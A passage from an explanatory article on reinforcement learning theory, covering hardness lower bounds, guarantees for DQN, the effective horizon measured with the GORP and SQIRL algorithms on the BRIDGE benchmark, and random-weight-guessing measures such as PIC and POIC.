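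| Weisz and colleagues, 2021 | Q*, V*, or both on reachable states | Simulator | About min(d^¼, T^½) | Rewards | Samples exponential in min(d^¼, T^½) |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Q* and V* | Simulator | 2 | Rewards | More than polynomial time, unless NP = RP |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Q* and V* | Simulator | 3 | Rewards | Time exponential in min(d^¼, T^¼), if the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds |

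Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised algorithm. The randomised exponential time hypothesis is a stronger claim than NP ≠ RP, because it holds that puzzles like the one above take exponential time even with randomness.

Training neural networks is also intractable in the worst case, yet it works in practice. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore examine whether reinforcement learning is harder than the supervised learning it relies on. They study block MDPs, in which the agent sees rich observations such as images, but a small number of hidden states determines what happens. The amount of data needed depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of images. They show that, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, exploration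 takes far more computation than prediction in some block MDPs. Under that assumption, even a perfect method for training networks would not make every block MDP tractable.

### Guarantees for DQN and other results from 2026

None of the results so far describes DQN as people use it. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, come closer. Earlier proofs treated the stored steps that DQN trains on as independent, although consecutive steps of a game are obviously related. Halgryn and colleagues allow for dependence that fades exponentially with time, and show how much it costs. If s measures how smooth the target function is and d is its effective number of dimensions, the error shrinks with n samples like

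n^(−s/(2s+2d)) instead of n^(−s/(2s+d)).

With s = 1 and d = 4, halving the error takes 64 times as much data if the samples are independent and 1,024 times as much if they are not.

The theorem still describes an idealised DQN. Here n is the number of stored steps in a single update, and each update finds the network that fits them best. The DQN of 2013 used 32 steps and only nudged the weights. The proof also needs three conditions that are hard to meet:

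- **Stationary data.** The stored steps come from one fixed policy. In real training the policy keeps changing.
- **Coverage.** The data must include enough of the situations that any policy met during learning would visit. This assumes away the exploration problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play hardly ever reaches the parts of the game that matter.
- **Completeness.** Applying the Q-learning update to any function the network can represent must give a function of the assumed smooth type. Steier remarks that conditions of this kind can rarely be checked. Using a larger network does not necessarily help, since it adds functions that must satisfy the condition too.

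Halgryn and colleagues used three small tasks, including the balancing task CartPole, to test their assumption about dependence within batches. The dependence did fade roughly exponentially, at least with a sampling scheme they designed for the purpose. This supports one assumption, but it does not show that the bound is close to DQN's actual error.

Zhang and colleagues address another weakness of worst-case bounds, which ignore how easy it is to tell good actions from bad ones. The gap of an action is the return lost by taking it once and playing optimally afterwards. In the five-cell game with γ = 0.9, moving up from cell 2 has a gap of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. Their bound on the total return lost during learning uses each action's gap separately, and it improves further when outcomes vary little. It is the first such bound for Q-learning with variance-based bonuses, but it applies only to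 tabular Q-learning. Without randomness, it grows as S·A·T^(16/3), and at T = 20 the factor T^(16/3) is about 8.7 million. The gaps also depend on the optimal Q-function, which is unknown before training.

The eluder dimension has also become more useful. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that it can be exponentially large even for logistic models, which pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. They therefore count only functions that fit almost as well as the true one. For logistic models, this local version is roughly proportional to the number of features. The exponential factor remains, but only in a part of the bound that hardly grows with further experience. The method needs a set of functions that contains the true one, and it has to search all plausible functions and actions together, which is hard in general. The result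 for logistic models also does not carry over to deep networks.

### What theorists expect from a lower bound

A lower bound for a class of environments applies to the hardest environment in that class, so PPO's success on Freeway does not contradict it. Theorists do not usually present these results as predictions of performance. Kane and colleagues, for example, present their 2022 result as part of a search for the minimal conditions under which efficient learning is possible.

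The negative results have helped show which conditions make learning efficient. If the optimal Q-function is linear and nothing is random, learning takes few samples. With noisy rewards, it can take exponentially many. Few samples are enough again if the learner has a simulator and there is a clear best action, but without the simulator the number can again be exponential. Wang and colleagues show that a polynomial number is enough without a simulator if a variance condition also holds, which roughly means that a policy's losses are not concentrated in a few rare states. Anyone who claims an efficient algorithm for linear Q-functions now has to say which extra condition it uses.

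This defence justifies the lower bounds, but someone still has to show that real tasks meet one of the sufficient conditions. Golowich and colleagues identify one plausible candidate. In block MDPs without randomness, good prediction is enough for efficient learning. Many benchmark games have no randomness after the first screen, but it is doubtful that they also have few enough hidden states, since some of the shortened games have over 100 million. Conserva and colleagues suggest giving up some generality and developing measures for particular environments, which is also the idea behind the effective horizon.

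## What do the environments that deep reinforcement learning solves have in common?

In the five-cell game, an agent can learn to play optimally from the results of random play. From the middle cell, random play reaches the reward 75% of the time after a move down and 25% of the time after a move up. Down is also the better move if the agent plays well afterwards. In the other two cells, too, the better move under random play is the better move under good play, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy plays optimally.

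Laidlaw and colleagues found that the same is true of about two-thirds of the 155 benchmark environments they examined, and that PPO succeeds far more often in those environments than in the others. They developed this finding into a measure called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of moves an agent has to plan ahead before random play becomes a good enough guide to what follows.

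### BRIDGE: 155 environments listed state by state

Checking whether the action with the highest Q-value under random play is also optimal requires the exact Q-functions of both the random and the optimal policy. A computer can calculate these from a tabular representation, a complete list of an environment's states, transitions and rewards. For many popular benchmarks, researchers did not know the number of states, so Laidlaw and colleagues made the lists themselves. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of Procgen games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal, sometimes through locked doors.

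The program that built the lists starts in the first state, tries every action, records each reward and next state, and continues until no untried action is left. It then merges states that show the same screen and lead to the same results. The merged lists have between 21 and about 35 million states. The environments have 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues had to shorten the games to keep the lists manageable. In nearly all the Atari environments, each action lasts 30 frames, or half a second, instead of the usual four. The episode ends when the player loses a life, and 28 of the 67 environments stop after ten actions, which is five seconds of play. The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because 28 of the Atari environments are versions of four games (Atlantis, Breakout, Freeway and Pong) at different lengths.

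PPO and DQN each ran on every environment for up to five million steps, with five seeds and two values of the hyperparameter that mattered most, so every environment got the same amount of tuning. The recorded sample complexity is the median over seeds at the better of the two values. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 environments and PPO in 95.

### How often random play points to the best action

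The table divides the environments by whether PPO solved them and whether it is optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-function, that is, to take the highest-valued action in every state.

| Greedy on the random policy's Q-function | PPO solved | PPO did not solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting PPO's success from the property alone is right in 116 of 155 cases (75%), compared with 61% for always predicting success.

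The property is much more common in some benchmarks than in others. It holds in all 33 MiniGrid environments, 42 of the 55 Procgen levels and 29 of the 67 Atari environments. Among the 13 Atari environments with at least 50 steps, only two versions of Freeway have it. It holds throughout MiniGrid because the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so an action has a positive value under the random policy exactly when the goal is still within reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every environment with this kind of reward has the property.

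The property cannot be the whole explanation, because the combination lock has it too. After the correct first action, random play has a tiny chance of opening the lock, and after any other action it has none. The best action therefore has the highest value, but an agent would need an enormous number of episodes to detect the difference. A useful measure also has to include how much random play that takes.

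### Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP)

Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It chooses the actions of an episode one at a time, from the first step to the last, and has two settings: k, the number of actions it plans ahead, and m, the number of episodes it plays to test each plan. At each step it does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of k actions.
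2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. Each one begins with the actions chosen in earlier rounds, continues with the sequence, and ends with random play.
3. It averages the rewards that each sequence earned from the current step onwards.
4. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

After T rounds, GORP has a complete list of T actions. In an environment without randomness, such a list is all an agent needs.

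In the three-step version of the five-cell game, with k = 1 and m = 3, moving up from cell 1 ends the game without a reward. Moving down and then playing at random earns the reward one time in four, so the chance of seeing it at least once in three episodes is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. In cell 2, random play after a move down succeeds half the time, so the chance is 1 − (1/2)³, or 88%. In cell 3, moving down earns the reward at once. GORP therefore finds the right sequence with a probability of at least 0.58 × 0.88, or 51%.

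This takes 3 rounds × 2 actions × 3 episodes × 3 steps = 54 steps. In general, GORP uses T rounds with A^k sequences each, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, so the total is

T²·A^k·m.

In such a small game, GORP is slower than random play, which needed at most 18 steps for an even chance of finding the reward. GORP can do much better than random play in longer games because it works out the correct actions one at a time instead of having to get them all right by luck in a single episode.

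### Lookahead, action gaps and the effective horizon

Random play can also make the wrong move look better. Suppose the three-step game has a second prize of 0.75 for moving up from cell 1. The best plan is still to move down three times and collect 1. But moving down once and then playing at random earns only 0.25 on average, so GORP with k = 1 would take the 0.75 however many episodes it played. With k = 2, it tests moving down twice and then playing at random, which earns 0.5 on average, still less than 0.75. With k = 3, it tests moving down three times and finds the better prize.

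The formal version of this lookahead starts from the Q-function of the random policy, Q¹, and improves it step by step:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that follows. Each step replaces one more random move with the best available move. An environment is k-QVI-solvable (for "Q-value iteration") if every policy that acts greedily on Q^k is optimal. The 104 environments in the first row of the table are 1-QVI-solvable, while the game with the second prize needs k = 3. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same trick to show that for any horizon T there is an environment that needs k = T.

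Most BRIDGE environments need only a small k, but longer versions of a game often need a larger one. Pong needs k = 1 when it lasts 20 steps, 6 at 30 steps, 13 at 50 and 42 at 100.

The number of episodes, m, depends on the action gap. In each state, the gap Δ is the difference between the highest value of Q^k and the next highest. (The gap in the bound by Zhang and colleagues assumed optimal play afterwards. Here most of the later play is random.) If an environment is k-QVI-solvable and has no negative rewards, GORP has at least an even chance of success with

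m = 6·ln(2TA^k) × max of Q^k(s, a)·V*(s) / Δ(s)²,

where V*(s) is the best possible return from state s, and the maximum covers all actions in the states that optimal play can visit. The product Q^k·V* limits how much returns vary between episodes. Telling two averages apart takes a number of samples proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference, so halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes.

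The effective horizon combines the two requirements:

H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ),

where mₖ is the smallest m that gives GORP an even chance of returning an optimal policy. Because A^k·m equals A^(k + log_A m), GORP's sample complexity with the best settings is exactly

T²·A^H.

This bound has H in the exponent, where the worst-case bound has the full horizon T. If H is much smaller than T, the environment is far easier than the worst case.

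Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the number of steps needed must sometimes grow exponentially with H. For any algorithm, there is an environment with an effective horizon of at most H in which the algorithm needs at least T·⌊T/H⌋·(⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1) steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof chains together combination locks of length H, each with its own reward. Some environments with a large H are still easy for some algorithms. The 20-cell corridor from the previous section has an H of about 20, yet R-MAX, which seeks out untried moves, needs at most 840 steps.

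### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

The table compares three ways of giving rewards in that corridor, where every wrong move leads to a dead end. It also includes two older measures that Laidlaw and colleagues tested against their own.

| Reward in the corridor | Effective horizon H | Planning window W | Covering length L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the last correct move | About 20 | 20 | Over a million episodes |
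| 1 for every correct move | 1 | 1 | Over a million episodes |
| The same total, paid at the last step | 1 | 20 | Over a million episodes |

In the first case, the reward is sparse. After a correct first move, random play gets the other 19 moves right in one of every 524,288 episodes on average. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of episodes per action to identify the correct move. Since log₂ of 500,000 is about 19, H is close to the full horizon of 20 moves.

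When every correct move earns 1, one episode per action is enough, because a correct move always earns at least 1 from that step onwards and a wrong move earns nothing. With k = 1 and m = 1, H is 1 and GORP needs 20² × 2 = 800 steps. It also needs only 800 if the agent receives the whole sum at the end, since a correct move still leads to a higher total than a wrong one, whatever random moves follow. A long delay does not make the task harder for GORP as long as the final reward reflects each early choice.

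The effective planning window, W, is the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose correctly if it ignores all rewards beyond them. It gives a bound of T²A^W. With delayed rewards, W rises from 1 to 20, because a shorter window contains no reward. The covering length, L, is the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. It gives a bound of T·L. L is large in all three cases, because random play rarely reaches the last cell, even when the agent doesn't need to go there to learn the first move.

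The formula for m in the previous subsection can be much too cautious. In the case with a reward for every correct move, it gives 263 episodes per action instead of one, which raises H to about 9. For the BRIDGE environments, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a sharper calculation that follows GORP through the table, bounds the probability of each choice GORP might make, and finds the smallest m for which the chance of an overall mistake is below one half.

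### Freeway

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The 50-step version has three actions: up, down and staying put. At the tenth step, the values are:

| Action | Value with random play afterwards | Value with optimal play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.136 | 5 |
| Stay | 0.118 | 4 |
| Down | 0.116 | 4 |

Random play rarely gets the chicken across, but it does slightly better after a move up, which is also the optimal move. The gap of 0.018 matters most for the bound.

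Laidlaw and colleagues report H ≤ 10.2, which gives 50² × 3^10.2, or about 180 million steps. That is more than 100 times what PPO and DQN needed, but the worst-case bound is too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. The published 10.2 appears to leave out the k in the formula. Including k raises the bound on H to 11.2, or about 540 million steps. The sharper calculation gives 8.1, or about 18 million steps, so the apparent omission doesn't change the conclusion.

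### How well does the effective horizon predict PPO and DQN?

Laidlaw and colleagues used four scores to compare five bounds with the measured results. The rank correlation measures how well a bound orders the solved environments by difficulty. The median ratio is the typical factor by which the bound differs from the measured number of steps. The AUROC is the chance that the bound is smaller for a randomly chosen solved environment than for a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accuracy is the share of environments that the best cut-off on the bound correctly classifies as solved or unsolved. Each cell gives the score for PPO first and DQN second.

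| Bound | Rank correlation | Median ratio | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T⌈A^T/2⌉ | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.57 / 0.67 | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length, T·L | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ / 3.9 × 10⁶ | 0.78 / 0.86 | 72% / 85% |
| Planning window, T²A^W | 0.69 / 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ / 8.0 × 10⁴ | 0.78 / 0.88 | 75% / 85% |
| Confidence bonus, S·A·T | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 67% / 77% |
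| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 86% / 86% |

The effective horizon, H, scores best in every column except the median ratio, where the confidence-bonus bound does better. H is still more useful for deciding which of two tasks to attempt, because it ranks environments far more accurately.

The worst-case bound depends only on the number of actions, A, and the length of the game, T. Its low correlation therefore suggests that H measures more than whether a game is short and has few actions.

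The advantage is smaller for DQN. DQN solved 75% of the environments, so always predicting success is right 75% of the time, while the covering length and planning window are both right 85% of the time. The accuracies are slightly overstated for every bound, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same environments they used to score it.

The effective horizon predicts PPO's results about as well as training DQN would. The sample complexities of PPO and DQN have a rank correlation of 0.77, and the two algorithms either both succeed or both fail in 129 of 155 environments (83%).

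Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues later built 43 environments with long effective horizons but short episodes and few states (*The Effective Horizon Challenge*). PPO found an optimal policy in only 8 of them.

### Does a result about GORP apply to PPO and DQN?

T²A^H is GORP's sample complexity, but it is not a proven upper bound for PPO or DQN. In the ten-step version of Alien, the bound is 2.8 million steps. GORP found an optimal policy in 27,000 steps and DQN in 63,000, but PPO had not found one after five million. In the ten-step version of Assault, the bound is about 20 billion steps, while PPO needed 268,000 and GORP 3.4 million.

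Laidlaw and colleagues partly link GORP to PPO and DQN in theory by analysing two intermediate algorithms. PG-GORP is a policy gradient method, like PPO, and FQI-GORP learns Q-values by bootstrapping, like DQN. With random exploration, both have bounds that are usually within a small constant factor of GORP's, when H is calculated with the looser formula. (The proof for PG-GORP covers only environments where k = 1 is enough.) However, both algorithms finish learning one time step before they move on to the next, and their proofs treat every state separately. PPO and DQN adjust the whole policy at once, using a network that shares its weights between states.

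The experimental link between GORP and deep RL is stronger. GORP's measured sample complexity has a rank correlation of 0.79 with PPO's and 0.65 with DQN's. It is typically within a factor of 7 of PPO's and 11 of DQN's. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE environments.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried GORP on the seven Atari games from the original DQN paper, using versions without randomness in which an episode could last up to 30 minutes. They gave each algorithm 50 million steps, set GORP's k to 1 and tuned its m for each game. GORP scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more.

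GORP's output in those games is a fixed list of button presses, which would be useless if anything in the game changed. Its high scores show how much an agent can learn from random play in a game that always runs the same way, but not that PPO and DQN learn by the same process. All three tend to do poorly in the same environments, which could be because they all depend on random exploration.

### Reward shaping and pretrained policies

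A practitioner can often change the rewards or the starting policy, and a useful theory would predict how that changes training time. Of the five measures, only the effective horizon depends on both. The covering length does not depend on the rewards, the planning window does not depend on the starting policy, and the worst-case and confidence-bonus bounds depend on neither.

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. In the standard form, the designer gives each state a potential Φ, a number that is higher for more promising states, and changes the reward to

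r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent gains no extra reward by going in circles, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every episode ends with the same potential, shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the best case, shaping turns a sparse reward into a dense one, which would cut H from about 20 to 1 in the corridor.

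Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid environments. Their potentials rewarded getting closer to the goal, opening doors and picking up objects. They then compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the actual change.

In the second test, PPO started from a pretrained policy in 82 Atari and Procgen environments. The Atari policies had learned to imitate human players, and the Procgen policies had trained on 500 other levels. The calculation of H used the pretrained policy instead of the random one.

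The combination lock shows why the starting policy can matter. Suppose a lock has 20 steps and two actions at each step. If a pretrained policy picks the correct action 80% of the time, its chance of completing the lock after a correct first action is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1 in 69, compared with 1 in 524,288 for the random policy. If it picks correctly only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 1 in 19 trillion. To avoid such cases, Laidlaw and colleagues used an entropy bonus during pretraining, which kept the policies from giving any action a probability near zero.

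The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, followed by the median factor between them.

| Prediction | Shaping, PPO | Shaping, DQN | Pretrained policy, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48, factor 2.4 | 0.35, factor 12 | 0.57, factor 2.7 |
| Planning window | 0.20, factor 2.1 | 0.70, factor 12 | Predicts no change |
| Covering length | Predicts no change | Predicts no change | −0.36, factor 25,000 |
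| No change | 0, factor 1.3 | 0, factor 1.9 | 0, factor 2.2 |

These numbers support a weaker claim than Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately predicts the effects of both techniques. H gives some idea of which changes will help PPO more, and the planning window ranks the effects of shaping on DQN considerably better.

Predictions from H are also less accurate about the size of the effect than simply assuming no change. Shaping typically changed PPO's sample complexity by a factor of 1.3, while the predictions from H were typically off by a factor of 2.4. The gap is smaller with a pretrained policy, where the typical change was a factor of 2.2 and the typical error from H was a factor of 2.7.

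The shaping test also includes only environments that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. It therefore leaves out the cases that would interest a practitioner most, where shaping turns a failure into a success or a success into a failure.

### Limits of the effective horizon

The effective horizon, H, can help explain why training succeeded or failed, but in this form it is not a practical way to predict the outcome, mainly because calculating it requires the full table of states, transitions and rewards. Making and analysing a table took up to five days, with as many as 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory, whereas training PPO or DQN for five million steps generally took two to eight hours. Anyone who has the table can also compute an optimal policy directly, without reinforcement learning.

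It is also unclear how far the results extend to games of normal length. The upper limit on H for Pong rises from 3.2 at 20 steps to 70 at 100 steps, where the bound is about 10⁵⁸ steps, too large to be useful. For Freeway, the limit rises from 9 at 70 steps to 55 at 100, then falls to 30 at 200. Nobody can calculate this limit for full-length Atari games because they have far too many states.

Deep RL agents nevertheless play full-length Pong very well, probably because they generalise, applying what worked in one state to similar ones. The effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation, because GORP learns what to do at each time step from scratch. In the 30-step version of Pong, GORP took over 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learned to hit the ball once and then used the same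 skill in every rally.

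## Does that explanation hold with randomness, image inputs and other tasks?

GORP, the algorithm behind the effective horizon, learns a fixed list of actions, so it works only if the environment runs the same way every time. Suppose a coin toss before each episode of the five-cell game decides whether the prize is at the top or the bottom, and the agent can see where the prize is. From the middle cell, any fixed list of moves fails at least half the time. GORP also cannot find a better first move, because moving up and then playing at random wins 75% of the time when the prize is at the top and 25% when it is at the bottom. The reverse holds for moving down, so both first moves win 50% of the time on average.

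Averaging the two kinds of episode separately would show which move is better in each. But an agent with image inputs may never see the same starting screen twice, so it must generalise from similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced GORP's averages with predictions from a neural network. They called the result SQIRL, for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning".

### How SQIRL works

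Like GORP, SQIRL has two settings, the lookahead k and the number of episodes m, and it works through the time steps from first to last. At step i it does the following:

1. It plays m episodes, using the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and random actions from step i onwards.
2. It trains a network to predict the remaining reward from the state and action at step i + k − 1. Because all later play is random, the network is learning the random policy's Q-function, Q¹.
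3. It works back to step i with k − 1 further rounds of regression. Each round trains the network towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the same kind of target that DQN uses. This is called fitted Q-iteration.
4. It fixes the policy for step i, which is to take the action with the highest estimate, and moves on.

With k = 1, there is no third stage. In the coin-toss game, the network learns that moving up from the middle is worth 0.75 when the prize is at the top and 0.25 when it is at the bottom.

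This design separates exploration from learning. In DQN, the network's current estimates influence which data it trains on next, and this makes the algorithm hard to analyse. SQIRL keeps its policy fixed while it collects each batch, so every regression is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

### The stochastic effective horizon

To bound the amount of data SQIRL needs, Laidlaw and colleagues define a version of the effective horizon that does not refer to GORP. They scale the rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. Δₖ is the smallest action gap of Q^k over all states and time steps. If acting greedily on Q^k is optimal, then

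H̄ₖ = k + log_A(1/Δₖ²),

and the stochastic effective horizon H̄ is the smallest H̄ₖ.

H̄ is cruder than H. In the 20-cell corridor with one reward at the end, both are about 20. With a reward for every correct move, H is 1, but H̄ is 1 + log₂(400), or about 9.6, because scaling makes each correct move worth only 0.05.

The proof also needs an assumption about the network. Given m independent examples whose average outcome is Q¹(s, a), its estimate Q̂ must satisfy

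average of (Q̂(s, a) − Q¹(s, a))² ≤ constant × F·log(m)/m,

where F reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. The average covers only situations drawn in the same way as the training examples, so the network does not have to be right about anything unfamiliar. In the later rounds, the typical error may be at most α times the error in the next step's values, plus a term that shrinks as m grows. If G is the counterpart of F for those rounds and D = F + G, SQIRL comes within ε of the optimal return after about

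k·T³·α^(2(k−1))·A^(H̄ₖ)·D/ε

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Most of these factors are simple to explain. SQIRL can choose a wrong action only where an estimate is off by at least half the gap Δₖ, and the frequency of such errors is at most proportional to the mean squared error divided by Δₖ². Random play tries each action only once in A times on average, so each step of lookahead can multiply the squared error by A. Keeping the share of mistakes below ε/T at every time step takes T/ε times as much data. The algorithm also needs T rounds of T-step episodes.

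Neural networks can meet the assumption if they can represent Q¹ to Q^k. This requirement is weaker than completeness, one of the conditions of the guarantee for an idealised DQN. Without completeness, the bound grows about fivefold with each extra step of lookahead.

The bound is still far too large to predict training time. For a neural network, D is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. With a million weights, five layers, 50 time steps and a tolerance of 0.05, the expression exceeds 10¹³ even before multiplying by A^(H̄ₖ). The useful evidence comes from experiments comparing SQIRL with PPO and DQN.

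### Sticky actions and full-length games

Laidlaw and colleagues made the 155 BRIDGE environments random by adding sticky actions, which means that at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieves at least 95% of the best possible return. This is a looser standard than the exact optimality they required in the deterministic versions.

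Each algorithm had five million steps. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. The table shows where SQIRL succeeded.

| Solved by | Environments | Also solved by SQIRL |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and DQN | 67 | 57 (85%) |
| PPO only | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| DQN only | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

SQIRL's successes and failures match PPO's in 80% of environments and DQN's in 83%, while PPO and DQN match each other in 75%. In environments where both algorithms in a pair succeeded, the numbers of steps they needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

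The explanation works less well for the environments that only PPO solved. PPO solved all eight versions of Breakout, including the 200-step one, but SQIRL solved only those of up to 30 steps. SQIRL also failed on the 40-step and 50-step versions of Freeway, which both PPO and DQN solved. One likely reason is that SQIRL has to divide its budget among the time steps. In a 200-step game, a budget of five million steps allows only 125 full episodes for each time step.

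Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL more than PPO and DQN. They tried five values of k in every environment and searched for the best m for each, whereas PPO and DQN each had two settings. The test for success was also lenient for all the algorithms. The researchers evaluated each policy every 10,000 steps and counted a success if any average over 100 episodes reached the optimum, so a slightly suboptimal policy could pass by luck.

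In six full-length Atari games with sticky actions, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two. GORP did poorly. These results extend the explanation beyond the shortened games, but the version of SQIRL tested differs from the one in the proof. It uses a single network for all time steps and reuses data from earlier rounds, so it can apply a skill learned at one point in the game at other points, an advantage the proof does not account for.

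### Environments built to have long effective horizons

The BRIDGE results don't rule out that the effective horizon only fits familiar benchmarks, because its inventors noticed the underlying pattern in those environments and then tested the measure on the same ones. The Effective Horizon Challenge tests prediction better. Laidlaw and colleagues built its 43 environments to have long effective horizons, so PPO and DQN should mostly fail on them if the theory is right.

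The environments have few states, short episodes, intermediate rewards and no randomness, so several common explanations for failure do not apply. They would be easy according to a bound based on the number of states, actions and time steps. Yet PPO found an optimal policy in only 8 of them (19%) and DQN in 12 (28%), compared with 61% and 75% of the original BRIDGE environments.

The result supports the theory's claim that long effective horizons make training hard, but does not test its claim that short ones make new tasks easy. The long-horizon environments might also share some other difficulty. Comparing pairs of environments that differ in effective horizon and little else would help rule that out.

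### Images and state vectors

Conserva and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result with Pharos, a software library that can present the same environment to an agent as an image or as a state vector, which is a list of numbers such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. The MDP is the same in both cases, so any measure calculated from the MDP alone gives the same prediction for both.

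They trained DQN on many variants of four kinds of environment, and used linear regression to predict its regret, the total reward it lost during training compared with optimal play. The predictors included the logarithms of three measures:

- **Effective horizon.**
- **Diameter.** This is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the fastest policy.
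- **Action gaps.** This is the sum of 1/(V*(s) − Q*(s, a)) over suboptimal actions, which is large when many wrong actions are nearly as good as the right one.

A single model for all the environments explained only 9% of the variance in regret, even though it also included the type of observation and the kind of environment. Separate models for each type of observation explained 30% with images and 60% with state vectors. The results varied widely when Conserva and colleagues fitted a separate model to each kind of environment.

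| Environment | Number of states | Variance explained | Statistically significant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Under 100 | 96% | All three measures |
| Breakout | Millions | 92% | Observation type, action gaps |
| Freeway | Millions | 67% | Observation type |
| Simple grid | Under 100 | 42% | Diameter |

The 67% for Freeway therefore says little in favour of the effective horizon, since only the type of observation clearly helped to predict regret.

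The 9% probably understates how much the measures can predict, because a linear model with one coefficient for the type of observation cannot represent an effect that changes direction. Images increased DQN's regret in the simple grids but reduced it in Freeway and Breakout. But the higher figures for single environments partly reflect the extra flexibility of fitting a separate model to each small group. With only four kinds of environment, two of them tiny, it is hard to know how well any of these percentages would generalize to other tasks. The finding does not seem to be specific to DQN, because PPO's results had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's.

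Regret also differs from the number of steps needed to reach an optimal policy. Suppose one agent earns nothing for the first half of training and then plays perfectly, while another earns 90% of the maximum from the start and never improves. The first agent has five times the regret of the second, but only the first would count as a success in BRIDGE.

The bound for SQIRL suggests how the two sets of results might fit together. It contains A^(H̄ₖ), which reflects the difficulty of learning which actions are good, and D, which reflects the difficulty of predicting values from what the agent sees. The effective horizon leaves out D. Each BRIDGE environment had only one kind of observation, so the tests there could not show the effect of changing the observations while keeping the task the same.

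### Measuring difficulty with untrained networks

All three measures in the Pharos study are normally calculated from a complete table of the environment, which can't be built for most practical tasks. Random weight guessing is an alternative that needs only a simulator. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) generated 10,000 networks with random weights for each of three small designs and ran each network for 20 episodes without training. In the balancing task CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks scored well enough to count as solving it, so finding a solution would take about 33 guesses on average.

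Unlike the random policy, a random network responds to a given state in the same way every time, so it can succeed at tasks that need consistent behaviour, which choosing each action at random would rarely produce.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned this method into a number. Policy information capacity, or PIC, measures how much a network's weights θ reveal about its return R:

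PIC = entropy(R) − average over θ of entropy(R given θ).

Entropy measures unpredictability. If half of the networks always win and the other half always lose, knowing which network is playing makes the return predictable, and PIC is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every network wins half of its episodes by chance, knowing the network does not help predict the return, and PIC is 0. PIC is also close to 0 in the combination lock, because almost every network earns nothing.

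However, PIC does not distinguish good returns from bad ones. It would also be 0.69 if half of the networks failed badly and the other half failed slightly less badly. Policy-optimal information capacity, or POIC, corrects for this by giving each episode a probability of counting as optimal,

p(O = 1) = exp((return − best return)/η),

and using O in place of R in the formula for PIC. The best return counts fully, and lower ones count exponentially less. Furuta and colleagues set η to the value that makes POIC largest.

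They compared both measures with the average scores of a range of learning algorithms on 12 standard control tasks. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, and PIC had a lower one. None of the tasks used Atari images. The method also takes a lot of computation. The test ran 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each, or 56 million episodes per task.

### The robot-arm test

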